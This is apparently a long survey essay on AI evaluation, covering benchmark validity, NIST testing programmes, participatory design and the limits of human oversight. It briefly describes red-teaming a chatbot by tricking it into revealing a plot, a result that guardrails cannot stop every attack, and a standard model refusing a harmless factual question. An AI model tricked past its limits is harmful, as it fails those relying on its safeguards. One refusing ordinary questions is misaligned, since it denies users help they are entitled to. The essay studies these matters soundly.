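The conversations help explain the gap. When researchers test a model alone, they give it the whole case in writing. Real users have to decide which symptoms to mention, and many left out details that mattered. The models often offered several possibilities, some right and some wrong, and users had to choose between them. Suppose, using invented figures, that users mention the decisive symptoms 70% of the time, the model then suggests the right condition 95% of the time, and users pick it out 60% of the time. They would succeed in about 40% of cases (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.6). A model that always suggested the right condition would raise this only to 42%, while users who always mentioned the decisive symptoms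 would raise it to 57%.

Participants in the trial were acting out someone else's illness, and people in real pain might describe it in more detail or in less. Developers have also replaced the models used in the trial. A newer model that asks better questions could close much of the gap, but its score on written cases would not show whether it had.

### What benchmark scores measure

Most published scores for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review of several hundred benchmarks, examined their construct validity (whether they measure what they are meant to measure) and found weaknesses in how their makers defined and measured abilities. For instance, a benchmark of medical exam questions may be labelled "medical reasoning", although a model could do well using memorized textbook material.

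The review recommends that benchmark makers define what they want to measure and choose tasks that represent it. They should keep unrelated skills, such as following formatting instructions, from affecting the score. They should also study the errors models make, report statistical uncertainty, and explain why the score supports their claims. Reporting uncertainty is easy and can change the conclusion. If one model gets 80% on a test of 200 questions and another gets 84%, the standard error of the difference is almost four points, so the second model's lead could easily be luck.

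Another weakness is that a model may have seen the questions during training. In July 2026, NIST opened a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation that keeps the test data secret. Outside organisations supply an original dataset and a task, and developers submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes a leaderboard with scores and measures of uncertainty. The platform began with results from one model on three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*). NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tasks.

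The platform makes comparisons between models fairer. If a hospital supplied records of sepsis patients, it could learn which model predicted best on cases that were new to all of them. The leaderboard would not show whether nurses respond to the alarms, because no nurses take part.

### Adding people to the test

NIST has a separate programme that does put people into the test, called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It combines three approaches in one evaluation, as Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*. One task in its pilot was for a chatbot to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which makes the difference between the three easy to see:

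1. In model testing, evaluators put prepared questions to the chatbot to check that it knows the series and keeps the ending secret.
2. In red teaming, testers try to trick it into revealing the ending, perhaps by pretending they have already seen it.
3. In field testing, people chat with it about the series as an ordinary viewer might, and may learn the ending without trying to.

If the chatbot passes the first two and fails the third, the problem is probably how it handles ordinary conversation. A single overall accuracy score could not show this. The Oxford researchers made a similar comparison by giving the same cases to the models alone and to people using them.

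ARIA's measure, the Contextual Robustness Index, reflects how well an application keeps working as intended across the settings in which people use it. It draws on assessors' judgements of the conversations and testers' answers to questionnaires. The results form a tree, so a reader can trace the overall score down to the separate judgements. This matters because the score depends on how much weight people choose to give each judgement. An application that users like but that sometimes misleads them could rank above or below a duller and more reliable one, depending on the weights.

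The pilot's other tasks, planning meals and suggesting places to visit, were also fairly harmless. Such tasks were sensible for a first attempt, since a mistake like spoiling an ending does no lasting damage. But success at them is weak evidence of how a system would perform for doctors or loan officers, who work under pressure and whose mistakes affect other people.

NIST has since proposed a more general method. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a draft that organisations can use to build their own assessments in four stages, starting from what they want to know. An assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts of interest. NIST published the draft in August and took comments until October. The method lets a hospital and a bank each ask relevant questions, but each has to work out what those questions are.

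### Deciding what to look for

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to decide what to measure before anyone chooses a metric. Evaluators start with the people who will decide on a system, use it or be affected by it. They ask these people what matters, study how the work is really done, and turn vague concerns into defined constructs with observable signs.

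The example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants software to help hire controllers for safety-critical posts. The software ranks applicants before interviews, and staff can question a chatbot about them. The operator's concerns lead to four constructs, and the last column of the table lists evidence an evaluator might collect for each.

| Concern | Construct | Possible evidence |
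|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save time or create extra work? | Productivity | Hours per vacancy, including time spent correcting the tool |
| Do staff rely on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance | How often staff notice a bad ranking planted among good ones |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Who has to answer for a poor appointment |
| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Interview rates for different groups, before and after |

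Evaluators also describe how the software could bring about each outcome. A ranking can influence recruiters through its scores and by putting some applications at the top of the screen, where a busy recruiter reads them first. Even a tiny gap between two groups' average scores might decide who gets an interview. Holmes and colleagues therefore distinguish what evaluators can learn from a model's output from what they have to observe in the workplace. They allow language models to summarise policies and suggest topics, but usually want evaluators to speak to staff directly about unwritten matters such as shortcuts and time pressure.

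If evaluators skip this step, they may blame or credit a model for effects that something else caused. For example, the rail operator might fill posts faster after installing the software because the operator also simplified its application form. The process produces a document, the "Context Brief", which records the constructs, the uncertainties and the evidence the operator needs for decisions such as whether to go beyond a pilot. The rail example illustrates the method but is not evidence that it leads to better decisions. To show that, organisations would have to compare evaluations designed with and without the method.

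Choong and colleagues, at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, address the next step, writing realistic situations to test. They asked experts in financial services to fill in a worksheet on how their firms use AI, covering the sector, use, direct and indirect users, intended outcomes, likely good and bad effects, and measures of success. They produced 107 detailed scenarios from six uses, including reports of suspicious transactions and support for call-centre staff. A language model expanded the material in three stages. People checked the titles and descriptions after the first stage, the users, risks and metrics after the second, and the full narratives after the third.

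When evaluators publish scenarios in this common form, others can more easily tell whether two tests are comparable. But the scenarios can only be as broad as the experts' view of the work. For example, a bank employee may describe a faster call as a success even though the customer had to call back the next day.

The use chosen for testing determines what an evaluation can find. In 2022 NIST planned a project on bias in credit underwriting, the decision about who gets a loan. In the later work on financial services, the use closest to lending is drafting credit memos, which summarise a borrower's position for bank staff. An evaluator could find that the memos are accurate and save time without learning whether the bank treats applicants fairly.

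### The case for monitoring after deployment

Field tests are slower than benchmarks. Epic released its second sepsis model in November 2022, but Wong and colleagues didn't publish the first multicentre validation by outsiders until February 2026. A developer of language models might release several new versions in those three years. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the sepsis model. But collecting the data need not take long. Emory's share of the study covered 54,420 visits over two months, and a hospital can look at its own results without waiting for a journal.

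Cost is a more serious obstacle, because many organisations that adopt AI have no evaluation staff. Wong and colleagues say health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. Some monitoring is cheap because hospitals already record the scores, diagnoses and treatment times. Interviews, observation and randomised trials cost much more, so it makes sense to reserve them for systems that can do serious harm.

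Results are also difficult to compare across organisations. Choong and colleagues concede that true like-for-like comparisons may be exceedingly hard in the real world, because organisations tailor evaluations to their own circumstances. The sepsis model did better at MetroHealth than at Michigan, but a reader can't tell from the AUCs alone whether this was because of the patients, the records or the way staff work. But a hospital choosing between two alarms mainly needs to know which works better on its own wards. Wong and colleagues were able to answer that question by running both versions on the same patients at the same time. The second version did better at all four health systems, which is stronger evidence than a comparison between hospitals would have been.

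A hospital can use the same technique before it switches on a new alarm, by running the software without showing anyone its scores. Schwartz and colleagues note that organisations often treat deployment itself as the test, sometimes with no requirement for institutional review. A silent trial protects patients from a bad model, but it doesn't show how staff respond to alarms, so the hospital would still need a limited trial with live alarms afterwards.

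During live monitoring, effective responses to alarms make a model look less accurate. If nurses act on an alarm and treat an infection before it becomes sepsis, the record will show a false alarm. In the study of Epic's second model, the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four health systems, so this probably did not distort the results much. A hospital whose rate fell would need a comparison group to tell whether the alarms had prevented sepsis or had been wrong more often.

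Security is another reason to keep testing. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every prompt designed to defeat it. A system that resisted every attack in testing may therefore still fail later. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, making regular updates and preparing to recover quickly.

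Monitoring protects people only if someone acts on the results. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of the Chicago police, who stopped using an algorithm for predicting involvement in gun violence, citing unintended use and misapplication. But in August 2025, four years after the Michigan researchers published their results, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model.

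## Does involving affected people change what is built?

Testing can show that a system harms people, but it need not give them any say in what happens next. Advocates of participation want them to have that say. In some experiments participants did change the system, but in most of the projects researchers have reviewed, they commented on a system whose purpose someone else had already decided.

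### What participants may decide

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked public involvement in planning by how much power it gives people. The two lowest of her eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, don't count as participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. On the placation rung, people may advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein illustrated participation without power with a French student poster that conjugates the verb "participate" and ends with "They profit". Real power starts with partnership, where citizens can negotiate. The top two rungs are delegated power, where citizens hold most of the decision-making seats, and citizen control, where they run the programme themselves.

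Four common practices differ in what they let participants decide. The examples imagine a city that is designing a new questionnaire for allocating housing.

| Practice | What participants may decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User-centred design | Nothing directly; designers study their needs and reactions | Caseworkers try a draft and point out confusing questions |
| Stakeholder consultation | Nothing directly; they comment and officials decide | Homeless people comment on the draft |
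| Participatory design | Features and rules, together with the designers | Homeless people and caseworkers help to write the questions |
| Public deliberation | Usually a recommendation, after hearing evidence and debating it | Randomly chosen residents advise on whether to score people at all |

The international standard ISO 9241-210 sets out an engineering version of user-centred design, which it calls human-centred design. A team studies the context of use, specifies what users need, produces a design and evaluates it against those needs, returning to an earlier step whenever the evaluation reveals a problem. Users take part throughout, but the organisation running the project makes the decisions, so a team could follow the standard faithfully and get no higher than the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder.

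Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, trace participatory design to labour organising, where the aim was to equalise power between workers and designers.

### WeBuildAI: voting by model

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people build part of an algorithm. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Dispatchers matched donations by hand, each handling more than 100 on a busy day. About 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would spread the food more evenly, but sending more of it to poor areas could mean longer drives for volunteers.

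Over a year, the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations took part in the following process:

1. The researchers picked eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and the time since its last donation.
2. Each participant chose between two imaginary recipients, 40 to 50 times. Software then estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor. A recipient's score is β · x, which means multiplying each of its factors (x) by the person's weight for that factor (β) and adding up the results.
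3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. After comparing both versions on 50 new choices, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rules.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings by the Borda rule. If there are m options, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to zero.
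5. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with reasons, and makes the final choice.

Participants also said how much each group's vote should count, and on average they gave the charity's staff 46% of the total weight. The table applies the real weights to invented rankings of three recipients, A, B and C.

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
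| Charity staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | B, C, A | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, A, C | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | C, B, A | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | | 111 | 143 | 46 |

B wins even though A has more first-place votes (46 against 43), so the staff can't always get their first choice, despite having the most votes. Each employee's model still counts about five times as much as that of each person from a recipient organisation, because three employees share 46 votes while eight people from recipient organisations share 24.

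Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. Food went to poorer areas, and the median distance dropped from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

Much of the improvement may have come from ending the dispatchers' habit of returning to recipients they had used recently, rather than from participation, since choosing recipients at random would have cut the index even further, to 32. The shift towards poorer areas does reflect what participants asked for. But Lee and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with one designed by experts alone, which might have done just as well.

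The process also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models showed more varied priorities. One volunteer came to trust the charity less because she saw that its staff gave little weight to the factors she considered most important, such as poverty.

The people who eat the food had no model of their own. Lee and colleagues reasoned that these people knew little about how donations reached them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. All but one of the participants were white. The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. One employee emphasised travel time when comparing cases, but income and poverty when writing rules. The results come from a simulation, and Lee and colleagues still planned a field test of the system.

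### Collective Constitutional AI: principles from the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to involve a sample of the American public in training a chatbot. They built on Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its models. The company's developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and train the model towards answers that fit them.

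The team, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults representative by age, gender, income and region. It screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool for collecting opinions, to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, such as making the AI report crimes.

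To choose among these, software sorted participants into two groups with similar opinions. The researchers multiplied each statement's estimated rates of agreement in the two groups to get its "group-aware consensus" (GAC):

GAC = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the public constitution. Suppose group A contains two thirds of the participants, and 95% of group A and 60% of group B support a statement. About 83% of all participants agree with it, but it scores 0.57 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. The cutoff had no democratic basis, because the researchers set it so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.

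*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The formula offers some protection, since either group can block a statement that the other likes, but it protects only the groups the software finds. People with a rare disability, for example, would probably be scattered across both groups and unable to block anything.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the standard model in all nine categories of a standard test, and performed about as well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept the landing as real, whereas the standard model refused to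 answer. Human raters saw little difference between the models overall, though the standard model had a barely significant lead on harmlessness.

Because nothing else differed between the models, this is stronger evidence than the food study that public input changed a system, but it is weaker evidence that the public got what it wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) says researchers had yet to investigate this question. On opinion-poll questions, the public's model matched Americans' views less well than the standard model did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion.

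Participants also had no say in what should happen when two principles, such as honesty and kindness, conflict. They did not see examples of the model's behaviour or debate with each other, and the process did not cover how Anthropic governs itself.

### How much power participants usually get

These two experiments gave participants unusually direct influence. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and found that participants had much less influence.

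| What participants could do | Projects (out of 80) |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

The zero may partly reflect how Delgado and colleagues searched. They looked for papers about the design of AI systems, so a project that participants had stopped at the outset would probably not have appeared. The other figures are harder to explain this way. Project leaders also chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. In interviews, researchers and practitioners blamed deadlines, budgets and company targets. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, and defended this as better than nothing.

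The newer catalogue *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) covers 131 projects, all with a documented way for people to influence decisions. Of these, 85 involved participants in defining the problem and 72 in governance. These more encouraging figures are not evidence of progress since 2023, because the projects were selected for participation, and Mushkani warns against treating the catalogue as a census. Even among these projects, only 16 involved people in training a model and nine in developing one.

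Commercial laboratories offered participants the least influence. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They concluded that companies' piecemeal efforts gave participants no decision-making power. The method interviewees mentioned most often was consulting outsiders, generally experts rather than members of the public. Participation cost money, no team clearly owned it, and companies saw little reason to publish what they learned. The sample was small, but many interviewees were already interested in participation, so they were more likely than most colleagues to know of good examples.

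Groves and colleagues also placed the methods on Arnstein's ladder, with surveys at the bottom and citizens' juries near the top. But a jury whose advice a company can ignore fits Arnstein's description of placation, so a method's rung depends on who has to act on the result.

### More recent evidence of change

Companies have tried more since those interviews. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports surveying over 1,000 people worldwide and comparing their views with its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document. OpenAI changed it based on the disagreements but decided which changes to make, which puts the survey on the consultation rung.

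Citizens had more influence over the outcome in *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), which describes a method for dividing a budget among proposed projects. A citizens' committee defined the fields that the projects should serve. These fields became settings in the algorithm and affected which projects received money. Each participant also got a receipt showing how the algorithm had spent their share of a virtual budget.

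By contrast, *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) combines models from many contributors into one system, but the researchers assembled and operated it themselves. The contributors therefore supplied much of the system without controlling it, and the researchers state that this is not collective governance.

A changed rule or document may not leave anyone better off. To find out, researchers would need to run participatory and non-participatory versions of a system side by side and follow the people affected. *The Right to AI* (2025) still lists such comparisons as something researchers could do.

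### Unpaid work and cover for decisions

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the language of participation to make a project look fairer than it is. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label pictures or correct a chatbot do work that improves the product, often without recognition or any influence over its use.

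Paying participants makes participation fairer as work. Lee and colleagues paid theirs $10 an hour, and *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* suggests dividing a system's income according to how much each contribution improves the results. But a company can pay people well and still ignore them. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, finds that participation can leave existing authority unchanged or even make it look more legitimate.

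To prevent this, an organisation can commit in advance. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links people's contributions to changes in the system. *The urban right to AI* (2026) favours rights to audit a system and conditions under which it must be paused. For example, a city might promise to suspend its housing questionnaire if an audit finds a racial disparity above an agreed level.

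*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that better records would probably not help, because the institution still decides what counts as input. For example, its form may have no place for a resident to say "do not score us at all." This objection is serious for a ledger that the institution designs and keeps alone, but weaker for a pause trigger that outsiders can enforce, because residents can use the trigger without the institution's agreement.

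### Who takes part, and who wins a disagreement

Volunteers tend to be people with spare time, and project leaders often recruit whoever is easiest to reach. Random selection reduces both problems and suits a system that affects almost everyone. It works badly for a system aimed at a small group, since a random sample of 1,000 adults would include very few homeless people. A city would do better to recruit homeless people directly for its housing questionnaire and let their own organisations help choose the participants, so that officials can't pick the most agreeable ones.

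Even a representative group may disagree, and many participatory projects have no rule for resolving disagreements. The Borda rule and group-aware consensus are two such rules, but the choice between rules can change the result. In the food example, A would have won if only first places had counted. Participants therefore need to agree on the rule before they know whom it favours. Neither experiment tested its rule on much disagreement, since the food participants shared most of their basic principles and Americans mostly agreed on general statements about chatbots. Lee and colleagues say that polarised groups may also need open debate.

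### The right to refuse

People who can shape a system but not reject it may end up improving something they never wanted. *Which Humans?* (2025) recommends starting with the problem and considering solutions that may not involve AI. Affected people could then have a veto before design begins, when stopping is still easy.

Affected people who cannot veto a system may still reject it later, at greater expense. Lee and colleagues describe scheduling software for Boston's schools, whose designers wanted to reduce racial disparities in start times. Residents objected that it ignored their other needs, and the city never adopted it. An advisory body can object without stopping a project, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did over a welfare model.

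A veto also has drawbacks, because rejecting a system leaves the existing arrangement in place. If the charity's volunteers had vetoed the algorithm for fear of longer drives, dispatchers would have kept sending 70% of the donations to 20% of the organisations. The clients of the neglected pantries lost most from that arrangement, and they had no vote on the algorithm.

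## Can a human in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

In the Pittsburgh food-rescue project, an algorithm ranked the possible recipients, but a dispatcher made the final choice. Many organisations rely on a person in that position to catch a system's mistakes, and many laws require one. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But "human oversight" covers very different jobs.

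| Kind of oversight | What people do | Example: a bank's loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Review every output before it takes effect | A loan officer confirms or reverses each recommendation |
| Supervising | Watch the system run, with power to intervene | The model decides alone; a manager watches the refusal rate and can suspend it |
| Governing the whole system | Decide whether to use it, for what and on which terms | The board reviews results by group each quarter and can withdraw the model |

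*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) calls the first arrangement a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop". A bank can use all three. A board that sees results for thousands of applicants can notice that the model refuses one group too often, which a loan officer who sees one file at a time probably can't.

An overseer needs information, competence, time and authority. A loan officer who sees only a score has no grounds for disagreeing with it. Even if she sees the whole file, she needs the skill to judge credit risk and enough time to do it. She also needs the authority to overrule the model, which she lacks in practice if her manager questions her every time she overrules it but never when she follows it.

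### Two hundred cases a day

Suppose a welfare office uses software to decide who is eligible for a benefit, and the software gets 2% of cases wrong. An official reviews 200 cases in an eight-hour day, which gives her 2.4 minutes for each. Four of the 200 decisions are wrong, so she meets an error about once every two hours. Suppose she spots 75% of the wrong decisions but also reverses 5% of the right ones.

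| | Software was right | Software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 196 | 4 |
| Official reverses the decision | 10 | 3 |
| Official approves the decision | 186 | 1 |

The reviewer corrects three of the machine's four wrong decisions but introduces about ten new errors. The office ends the day with about eleven wrong decisions, compared with the four it would have had if she had approved everything without reading it.

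The cause is the low base rate of errors. If the software is wrong in a share e of cases, and the official catches a share s of its errors but reverses a share f of its correct decisions, she reduces the number of errors only if

s × e > f × (1 − e)

With e at 2% and s at 75%, f has to stay below about 1.5%, which means fewer than three mistaken reversals a day. A more accurate system is harder to oversee case by case, because this limit falls with the software's error rate. If the software gets only 0.2% of cases wrong, she has to make less than one mistaken reversal every three days.

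The calculation also assumes that the official is as alert at four in the afternoon as at nine in the morning. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruption and heavy caseloads. If the official catches 75% of the errors before lunch and 25% after it, she will find two of the four.

The office can get better results from the same official by changing what happens when she objects. Suppose her objection sends the case to a colleague, who has the same abilities and judges it independently. The colleague looks at 13 cases instead of 200, and about two decisions that day are wrong. The office might also accept more errors if they were less serious. Paying ten people who don't qualify could do less harm than cutting off three who do.

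### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) explains that this bias can produce errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they act on bad advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

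People also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. American judges often overrule risk scores that recommend releasing a defendant before trial. According to Green, these decisions have raised detention rates, and judges are often harsher towards black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

The same person can have both habits. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which police officers followed an AI's advice when it matched their professional intuition. Such an officer provides little protection against the machine's mistakes, because he will accept any he would have made himself.

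### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. They included 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial American tools used in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by what they asked for:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. An agency can get round such a rule by adding an official who approves everything.
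- Fourteen emphasise human discretion, usually by leaving the final decision to a person.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of them defines it precisely, but they suggest that overseers should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

Green argues that most evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse, because a promise of human oversight reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a system it should have rejected.

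Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, so it relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green finds this circular, because the score can only improve sentencing by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to consult it if it may not change any.

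Some official guidance also treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human is only rubber-stamping its decisions. But in the welfare office, a perfect overseer would agree with the software 98% of the time, and an official who wanted to look independent would have to reverse correct decisions.

Green proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. In the first stage, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. Researchers would start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, then repeat them with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would also plan how to monitor overseers after launch, for example by checking whether they overrule the algorithm more often for one racial group. In the second stage, the public or an elected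 body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, under which city departments need the council's permission.

Green's evidence supports the demand for testing better than it supports a general pessimism about overseers. He acknowledges an exception in child welfare, where staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. He also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, even though they are bad at deciding when to depart from it. An agency that rejects an algorithm may go back to officials who make more mistakes without it, and his procedure doesn't require the agency to test those officials. He replies that an agency can choose other reforms instead of the algorithm or the status quo.

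### The nearest human takes the blame

An overseer who can't prevent a mistake may still be held responsible for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The public blames a person who had limited control over an automated system, and this protects the system's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France flight and the safety driver in an Uber car.

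Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a black man because of a false facial-recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but the department's leaders had chosen to give him such an unreliable tool.

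Green thinks making agencies justify an algorithm in advance would help here too, because the signed justification would show who decided to adopt it. He adds that even perfect overseers would not make every system acceptable. For example, more accurate matches would not satisfy someone who objects to police surveillance in principle.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported how well people performed alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

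People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people working alone. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23). On the measures used, an organisation would have done better on average to use only the stronger of the two.

The average covers two situations with very different results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment on different tasks and clearly found this pattern.

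| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, people reduced the AI's error rate from 27% to 10%. In the hotel task they raised it to 31% because, like the official in the welfare office, they reversed more good answers than bad ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

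The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI reduced accuracy when people had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as most overseers do. It seemed to help when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but the gain was not statistically significant. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether this works.

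Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October they had 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both measures. The researchers call that finding exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves.

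Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, but the doctors in this trial made little use of the advantage it already had.

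### Biased advice in hiring and lending

These experiments mostly measured accuracy, but lawmakers also expect overseers to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a loan they would repay, then trained AI models on this real behaviour. Acting as employers or lenders, the professionals chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if that person had done more sums or repaid more. One group had no AI advice. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

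The professionals followed even the strongest advice only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one. They also rated the two as equally fair, although the researchers had told them what kind of AI they were using.

The small influence was enough to spread the bias. Without AI, male professionals tended to choose women. With the biased AI they tended to choose men, and with the fair AI they showed no preference. The biased AI had a weaker effect on female professionals. Italian applicants also fared worse when professionals used the biased AI, and the fair AI did not stop German professionals from favouring Germans. The researchers had worried that better information on everything else from a fair AI might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, but they found no clear sign of this.

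The advice did not improve the professionals' choices either. Lenders got back about 109 points per 100 lent without AI, 110 with the biased AI and 107 with the fair one. If they had always followed the advice, they would have got back 120 with the biased AI and 115 with the fair one. These two figures may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers had no separate data to test it on.

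The stakes were a few euros, the task was unfamiliar to some participants, and nobody could complain about a decision. Professionals might take more care at work, but they might have less time. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

### Does relying on AI erode skill?

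A competent overseer may become less skilled after months of working with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen for them.

Four Polish clinics introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

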